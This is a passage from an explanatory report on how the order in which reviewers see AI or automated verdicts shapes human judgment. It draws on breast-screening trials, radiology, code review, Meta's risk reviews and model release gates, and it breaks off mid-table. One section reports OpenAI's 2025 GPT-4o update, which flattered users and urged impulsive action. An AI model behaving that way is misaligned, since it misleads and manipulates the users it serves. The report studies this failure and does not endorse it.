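Blind labels can be wrong even though the classifier hasn't influenced them. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, examined four collections of online messages that people had rated for hate speech, offensiveness, violence or acceptability. Annotators were unanimous on 0.5% to 36% of messages, depending on the collection. On average, 26% to 47% of annotators departed from the most common rating. These figures probably overstate disagreement about whether to block a post, because annotators used four- or five-point scales. The collection with the least unanimity also had about 32 annotators per message, while the others had five or six.

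Disagreement among reviewers limits the score any classifier can achieve. If each reviewer gives the majority's answer 85% of the time, a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score only 85% against a single reviewer. The company should therefore keep every individual verdict and compare the classifier's agreement with reviewers to the reviewers' agreement with one another. This comparison is valid only if reviewers judge without seeing the classifier's output, because suggestions also made people agree with one another more in the New York experiment.

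Adding reviewers can show how opinion divides on a post but can't settle what the policy should be. Under Duolingo's revised guidelines, for instance, saying "This is a vegetarian restaurant" doesn't make the speaker a vegetarian. Among the relabelled sentences, the old and new labels for the speaker's gender agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (above 0.9) but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese (below 0.1). A company that changes its policy this much needs a new blind sample, because the old one measures how well the classifier follows rules that no longer apply.

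## What medical screening shows about order

A moderation company has to pay for an audit sample to find out what its filter missed. Breast screening programmes learn about many of their misses without an audit, because a woman whose cancer was missed may later feel a lump, and a registry records the diagnosis. A cancer diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next scheduled one is called an interval cancer.

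Screening is also informative because readers find cancer in only about 5 to 7 of every 1,000 women, which is rare enough for the rare-target effect to matter. The programmes are large enough to count rare misses, and researchers can randomly assign women to different complete workflows. The decisions affect real patients, unlike those in the experiment with X-rays of dogs.

### Double reading

European programmes normally have two radiologists, called readers, examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but differ in whether the readers see each other's verdicts. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme in which neither reader saw the other's verdict. If they disagreed, the most experienced screening radiologist reviewed both verdicts and made the final decision, a step called arbitration. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden,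 the second reader sees the first reader's assessment from the start. In Germany, the two readers work independently, and if either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist. They recall the woman for further tests only if the suspicion persists.

Breast cancer screening still misses many cancers when two readers check each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% for the German screening programme between 2011 and 2016.

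### What readers saw in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Skåne to either standard double reading or a workflow that used Transpara, a commercial AI program. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. One reader then examined scans scored 1 to 9, and two examined those scored 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself.

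Readers received different information at different times:

| Information | Scans | When the reader saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | All that the AI had scored | From the start, in the worklist and beside the images |
| Flag for extra-high risk | Roughly the top 1% | From the start |
| Marks on suspicious areas | Scores of 8 to 10 | After reading the scan without them |
| First reader's assessment | Score of 10 | Available to the second reader |

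Readers knew the AI's overall rating before they judged, but not which areas it had marked as suspicious. They switched on the marks themselves at the end of each reading, so the marks stayed hidden until then only if readers followed instructions.

The designers gave readers the score early to create a "beneficial bias", as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. They hoped readers would raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was more likely. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in MASAI, about one in 13 scans with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 1,200 of the other scans.

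Readers often overruled the AI. They were instructed to recall women with extra-high-risk scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

### What the trial measured

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and Hernström and colleagues reported the other counts.

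| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

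The number of readings fell by 44%, mainly because about 92% of the scans in the AI group needed only one reader.

The trial was designed mainly to test whether the new workflow would increase interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with the new workflow, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase as large as 20%, but doesn't show that the AI reduced interval cancers.

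The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it depends on which cancers were detected. The published figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers (338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more known cancers in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones probably had undetected counterparts in the control group.

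Some of those cancers may appear at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. If the control group also had 420 cancers, standard double reading found only 62% of them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless findings are less likely to explain most of the difference. But two years of follow-up still leaves some missed cancers uncounted.

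### Why MASAI doesn't isolate order

MASAI is strong evidence for the complete workflow in the setting where the researchers tested it. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* points out that the trial took place in one country and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

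The AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most scans had one reader instead of two, and readers saw a score before judging, saw marks afterwards, and were told to recall nearly everyone in the top 1%. An early low score could have made readers miss some cancers while the later marks helped them find a larger number, and the trial would show only the net gain.

To test the order of disclosure, researchers would need another group that used the same software and the same number of readers per scan but hid the score until the reader had recorded a verdict. To test selection, they could keep the screen the same and send every scan to two readers.

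ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, provides an indirect comparison with MASAI. Its radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, and scans that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, whereas detection in MASAI rose by 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that giving readers the AI's results during reading may explain part of the difference. But the two studies also used different software, so the comparison can't confirm this.

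### A tag before reading and an alert afterwards

Germany's PRAIM study used AI output both before and after the radiologist's judgment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious scans "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist. It also selected a small number of highly suspicious scans for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

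The study counted a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted a report through the AI viewer.

| AI group | Number | Share of 260,739 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tagged "normal" | 154,891 | 59.4% |
| Cancers found in those scans | 20 | 0.008% |
| Scans selected for the safety net | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Scans with an alert shown | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Scans with an alert accepted | 1,077 | 0.4% |
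| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 | 0.2% |
| Cancers found after an accepted alert | 204 | 0.08% |

The safety net is a working version of a screen that shows the automated verdict only when the reviewer disagrees with it. The German radiologists accepted 48% of its alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the judgments that differed from their program's. The German radiologists saw fewer, higher-confidence warnings, had to respond to each one, and were judging real patients' cases. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these differences mattered most.

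About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one correct disagreement alert in 28 in the moderation example. The difference shows the value of reserving alerts for very high scores. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The 1,156 rejected alerts may include more cancers, but the women involved had not yet had the two to three years of follow-up needed to find out.

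The normal tag saved time, as radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on the others. They still recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans and found 20 cancers among them, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across the whole AI group.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found one cancer in about 7,700 tagged scans, compared with one in about 4,300 scans with the same rating in the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer. There were only 45 of these cancers in total, so chance could just about explain the gap. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with tagged scans (12 per 1,000, compared with 11 in the control group), which doesn't suggest that they were less careful in general.

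Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, instead of 17.6%, and its recall rate would have been 15% lower. This is the best evidence here for letting software clear items without human review, but the result was calculated, not observed in practice.

PRAIM was not randomised, and the early tag, which was meant to save time, affected when radiologists used the AI. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features that helped with difficult scans. As a result, the control group contained 3,140 scans that qualified for the safety net, but radiologists saw no alerts for them because they were not using the AI viewer.

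The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before the correction, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the control group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Afterwards, its rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 compared with 38.3. The correction also raised the AI group's detection rate from 6.4 to 6.7 per 1,000 and lowered the control group's from 6.0 to 5.7. Several checks supported the corrected figures, but these figures are less secure than those from a randomised trial. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

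PRAIM linked 204 cancers to alerts that appeared after a human judgment. Because the study had no group with only the tag or only the alert, it can't show how many of those cancers radiologists would have found if they had seen the alert first.

### Starting from another reader's marks

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether it matters if a human or an AI makes the first judgment. Four radiologists acted as second readers for scans from 220 women, who had 95 cancers in total. They started with marks from either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and could keep, remove or add marks. The marks looked the same whatever their source, but for a random half of the cases, the second readers learned whether the source was human or AI.

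| | AI read first | Human read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The AI raised many more false alarms than the human first readers. Across AI and human first readings combined, the second radiologists corrected about half of the false alarms (193 of 394) and 20 of the 52 missed cancers. Anchoring may explain some of the mistakes they left uncorrected, but none of them judged the scans blind to the first reading, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway.

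Second readers corrected first-reader errors more often when they knew whether a person or the AI had made the marks (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know). A moderation company could easily test this by telling senior reviewers whether a person or the classifier had flagged each post.

Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer after a first reader's error if that reader was the AI rather than a human. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinized the AI more closely, but the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. They also dismissed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI.

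These readers were far more cautious than radiologists in a real programme. If 0.6% of the women had had cancer, as in ordinary screening, the readers would have recalled 168 to 208 of every 1,000, compared with about 20 in MASAI. The high share of cancers in the test and the lack of consequences for recalling a woman probably contributed.

### False findings and experience

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. When they used the AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images. The AI produced a false finding on ten of the scans.

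| Experience | Rated "unremarkable" without AI | Rated "unremarkable" with the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The ratings are for the exact parts of the blood vessels that the AI had wrongly marked. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false findings, compared with 9 when they read without AI. The change among moderately experienced radiologists could be due to chance.

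But the inexperienced group also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the more experienced groups found at least 94% without it. A company that hides the classifier's verdict from new reviewers to prevent over-reliance may be hiding it from the people it would help most. MASAI addressed inexperience by letting only radiologists with more than two years' experience read scans alone.

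People can follow an AI's finding without believing it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A moderator who overrules a flag and turns out to be wrong could face a similar problem.

The experiment had only three radiologists at each level, so one unusual person could change a group's result. The researchers first showed participants five correct AI findings to build trust. Half of the scans then had false AI findings, which are much less common in ordinary work. Everyone who used the AI saw its marks first, so the experiment compared seeing them first with not seeing them at all.

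### AI as one of two independent readers

If neither reader sees the other's verdict, reading order should matter much less. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, examined this arrangement with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. Three specialists had labelled each photograph separately, without seeing the AI's output. The researchers reconstructed what would have happened if the AI and one specialist had each given a verdict and another specialist had settled disagreements.

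This would have taken 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read first and a third settles disagreements. Swapping the roles of the two specialists who work with the AI can't change a final decision, because the decision is always the majority of the same three recorded verdicts. The swap changes only how often the arbitrator has to read a photograph, just as order changed only the workload in the 100,000-output example.

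| | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal vein occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among specialists (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity, human pair | 84.5% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Sensitivity, AI and human | 84.2% to 95.0% | 95.9% to 96.8% | 98.5% to 99.4% |
| AI false alarms corrected | 64% to 94% | 90% to 97% | 99.6% to 100% |
| AI misses corrected | 3% to 30% | 46% to 54% | 0 or 1 of 2 |

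(The sensitivities include arbitration. The ranges show the results for different pairs of specialists.)

The specialists corrected the AI's false alarms much more often than its misses. Correcting either kind of error required both specialists to disagree with the AI. They nearly always agreed that a healthy eye was healthy, but they often missed the same cases of macular degeneration as the AI. If the first specialist also missed the disease, the photograph never reached the arbitrator.

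The specialists' labels also helped define the correct answers, which favours the human pair. Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes the AI. Real arbitrators usually know there has been a disagreement, whereas the reconstruction used labels that specialists had given blind.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) partly fills this gap. The study used scans from 50,000 women in England's National Health Service, replaced the second reader with AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases as they normally would. Sensitivity and specificity were no more than five percentage points worse than with two human readers.

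### Where moderation differs

No test can settle whether a joke is hateful in the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a woman has cancer. Macular degeneration is the closest medical comparison, because specialists labelled anywhere from 7.8% to 17.4% of photographs as diseased. Even there, Baek and colleagues could leave out 131 photographs that a senior specialist was unable to classify, whereas a moderation team has to decide its borderline posts.

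The disease also stays the same while researchers study it. In MASAI, they could follow women for two years and then apply the results to the next group, whereas a platform might rewrite its harassment policy halfway through such a trial. Even when the disease stays the same, a threshold may work less well on new data. The eye software's thresholds were chosen from earlier data to give a sensitivity of 99%, but its sensitivity for macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy was about 93% on the hospital's photographs.

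Radiologists also learn what happened to the women they recalled. The increase in cancer detection in MASAI was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from this feedback when to trust the AI, though chance could also explain the difference. Moderators who rarely hear about their mistakes might not improve in the same way.

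The workloads also differ. In MASAI, the AI reduced the number of people reading most scans from two to one. A large platform can't have even one person read every post, so its filter has to decide which posts nobody will read, and MASAI provides no evidence about that decision.

Finally, spammers can adapt to a filter in a way that tumours can't. In MASAI, it was safe to give low-scoring scans less attention because few of them contained cancer. But spammers who discover that a certain misspelling scores 0.20 can use it in every message. The low-scoring posts, which nobody reads, would then contain much more harm than when the company set its thresholds.

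## How order works in decisions to release code, products and models

The company with the health chatbot must also decide whether to release each new version of the chatbot. A release gate is the point where a company either releases a code change, product or model or sends it back to the people who made it. Blocking here means holding a release, so a false positive holds back a good version and a false negative releases a bad one.

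### How a gate differs from a queue

A release team makes a few large decisions, compared with the thousands of small ones a moderation team makes each day. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one bad update could affect a huge number of them within days.

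With so few release decisions, people can judge every one. Reading all 100,000 outputs in the running example takes 833 hours, but ten experts who each spend a day with a new model use only 80. However, nobody can measure how good the experts are from so few cases. If they object to the only bad update out of five, their measured sensitivity is 100%, but that figure comes from a single release.

A release team also reviews many measurements, such as scores for maths, coding, safety and user preference, and some will look bad by chance. If 20 independent tests each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, about 64% of good versions will fail at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Teams therefore get used to explaining away bad results, and may do the same with a real warning.

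A release usually has a launch date, so anyone who wants to delay it has to give colleagues a reason. A vague worry is a weak reason when most of the scores are good.

### A code change, from tests to approval

Suppose a developer at the chatbot company changes the code that looks up medicine doses and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Automated tests run first, and if one fails, the developer has to fix the problem. Once the tests pass, a colleague reads the change, comments on it and either approves it or asks for more work.

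When a code change goes through automated tests and then human review, either check can block it. The reviewer reads changes that passed the tests, whereas a moderator with a filtered queue reads content that the classifier flagged. The reviewer can therefore catch faults that the tests missed, but may never see a good change that the tests wrongly rejected.

Many companies now add a program that writes review comments in ordinary language. If its comments go to the code's author first, the human reviewer may read a better version. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of one such program, counted 88 changes that developers saved after the program commented and before a human review. The study found no conclusive evidence that the program consistently saved time, though most developers thought it improved the code.

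### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Problems can arise when the human reviewer also starts from the program's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions.

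In one condition, developers worked alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written that review but told the developers that a program had generated it. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments they received and add their own.

| | Worked alone | Started from ChatGPT's review | Started from the complete review |
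|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they received | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

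(The 50% figures are medians. The issue counts are averages.)

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it had already mentioned. They added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone. The problems they found in the same program were also more alike from one reviewer to another, which reduces the benefit of asking a second person.

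The extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues 1.6, though their agreement was weak (about 0.3, where 1 is perfect). One of ChatGPT's comments was praise for a piece of code with a suggestion to explain it better. ChatGPT also missed a serious bug in a program that used base 8 to convert numbers to hexadecimal, which is base 16.

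ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the two had missed faults independently, together they should have found roughly 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58), but developers given ChatGPT's review found 50%. Tufano and colleagues suggest that the review discouraged developers from searching elsewhere, but ChatGPT may also have found mainly the faults that developers would have noticed anyway. Combining its comments with the reviews that developers wrote alone would help separate these explanations. The experiment was also small. It estimated that ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted fault, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to doubling them.

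The longer average times could be due to chance, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. But developers showed no sign of saving time, even with the complete review, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing reviewers the automated review only after they finish their own. This order would keep the automated review from influencing their first search for problems, but it wouldn't save time. Reviewers might also stick to their first conclusions, as in the X-ray experiment, where radiologists who had already given an answer almost never changed it. Developers might be more willing to change theirs, because they can check a comment about a wrong number base in seconds.

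An earlier experiment, reported in *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), found a more helpful effect. Some reviewers were shown an existing comment about one bug. When the bug was of a type that reviewers don't normally consider, those who saw the comment were more likely to find another of that type and no less likely to find other types. One comment may work as a reminder, while a full list of issues may make reviewers think the search is finished. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

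Newer AI reviewers can inspect the rest of a project and use development tools, so they may find more serious faults than GPT-4 did. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason not to trust automated reviews too much.

### What else reviewers see first

Developers may prefer the order that influences them more. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed an AI review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they found more faults when the AI review came first.

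Meta tested a program that turned code reviewers' comments into suggested code. In randomised trials, reviews took longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, even though using them was optional, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that the delay disappeared when Meta showed the suggestions to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

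Information about the author can also influence a review. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label biased their ratings, but the AI label did not. A company that hides the automated review until a person has judged the code could also hide the author's job title.

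### When code arrives faster than people can read it

All these designs depend on somebody having time to read the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

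Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI caused only part of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. But reviewers had to deal with the whole increase.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
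| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the percentages in the table, people commented on about 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310, so they did more detailed reviewing in total. But the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99.

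The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The changes were also larger, so reviewers probably read less closely, although a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully.

The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers did not fix bugs unusually often after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also gave developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains were probably larger than most companies could expect.

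Towards the end of the study, the company started sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Selection became filter-first, because software now selected which changes a person had to read. He and colleagues measured how many changes each kind of review covered, so their results can't show whether people read the AI's comments before judging the code.

Human review has not declined this much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate barely changed over the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap.

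He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go out without human review. Otherwise, the choice will depend on who is busy at the time. The chatbot company, for example, might automatically approve corrections to its help pages but require a person to read any change to doses.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta has used automation to reduce the number of product launches that people review. For years, its staff checked new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. heise online's *Internal documents* noted an exception for the European Union, where legal requirements are stricter.

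Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team must do about them. NPR reported that the team itself must then verify that it has met those requirements before launch.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. When Fortune (2025) asked about NPR's report, Meta repeated the distinction between low-risk and complex decisions but neither confirmed nor denied the details.

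Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller account to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said the system applied rules people had written in advance, for example about deleting data. People would assess any issue the system flagged and any area the rules didn't cover. The process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

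These accounts are compatible if "decision" means something different in each. People may decide on a rule once, and software may then apply it to hundreds of products that no person assesses individually. Sherman's list also includes youth protection, one of the areas NPR had called sensitive. A sensitive area can still contain simple cases, but someone has to define which cases count as simple.

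Meta has since expanded the role of AI. In March 2026, Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) that AI was now at the core of the programme. He said that it identifies legal requirements, fills in documents in advance and catches possible problems before launch, and that this strengthens experts' decisions and makes reviews faster and more accurate.

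The process depends heavily on the questionnaire. Suppose the chatbot company used a similar one for a feature that remembers a family's medical questions. The product team might answer "no" when asked whether children will use it, because only parents have accounts. Nothing in the answers would then cause the system to flag the children's health data, and the feature might never reach an expert. Experts could estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of unflagged features, if they examined the products themselves as well as the teams' answers.

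When an AI fills in documents in advance, an expert may check what the draft contains and overlook what it leaves out, as the developers seemed to do with ChatGPT's reviews. To prevent this, the company could ask the expert to list the main risks before opening the draft.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

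OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that the company had before the launch:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific release test for sycophancy | None existed |

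The expert testers were experienced model designers who talked to each new version, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

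The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then used the same kind of ratings, among other measures, to judge the trial. Training on these ratings could therefore make the model more flattering, and the same bias could then improve its results in the trial. The experts, however, could notice something that the ratings didn't measure.

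Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user trials override the experts' judgment. The account supports that view, but it doesn't show that a different order would have helped. OpenAI ran the user trial after its safety checks, but doesn't say whether the experts had seen any scores before giving their impressions. The managers had both kinds of evidence when they decided, and gave more weight to the users.

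Hindsight also makes it easy to overrate the expert testers. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they thought every new version was slightly off, their unease about this one was weak evidence. A dated record of their impressions of each update would have shown how often their unease was unfounded.

OpenAI then said that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

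### What is known about releases in 2026

In its 2026 publications, OpenAI says more about what it measures than about the order in which people see the results. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that evaluation results inform the company's decisions about safety and deployment, but doesn't say whether staff record their own view of a model before they see its scores.

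Even a public explanation for a cancelled release might not reveal whether people or automated evaluations noticed the problem first. If a company announced that it had held back a model because of worrying results in internal tests, for example, outsiders couldn't treat the decision as evidence for either order.

### Tests that reject good work

Automated tests can also reject good work, which is harder to notice because nobody outside the company sees the result. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to measure new models. For each problem, a model tries to fix a fault in real software and gets credit only if its fix passes hidden tests.

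OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem required a program to recognise a certain kind of label in code. The tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

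The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Three experts had independently checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but their review didn't prevent these flaws.

These tests made sense in their original setting because the developers who wrote them had already chosen a solution and wanted to make sure it worked. The tests became unfair only when other people used them to judge different solutions to the same problem. A company can make the same mistake if it uses tests written for its old chatbot to decide whether to release a new one.

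Flawed tests can also pass a model that has memorised the original solution and fail a more capable one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which it had evidently learned during training.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, formed their own judgment before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249 broken.

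This fits the idea that people notice more when they judge first, but it isn't a fair test of order. The engineers differed from the researcher in number, training and method, and they may have been too quick to call a task broken. Both reviews also covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find flaws in the other 445. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

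Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A release gate built on such tests could therefore both reject good versions and accept bad ones.

### Three ways to build the gate

A company can combine expert impressions and automated results in at least three ways. Suppose the chatbot company considers 50 new versions over several years, and five have a serious problem. Its metrics stop three of those five and five of the 45 good ones. Experts who haven't seen the metrics would object to 80% of bad versions and 20% of good ones, whatever the metrics showed. Suppose also that seeing good metrics first would make experts drop half of their objections.

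| Design | Bad versions released | Good versions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics first, experts can only comment | 2 | 5 |
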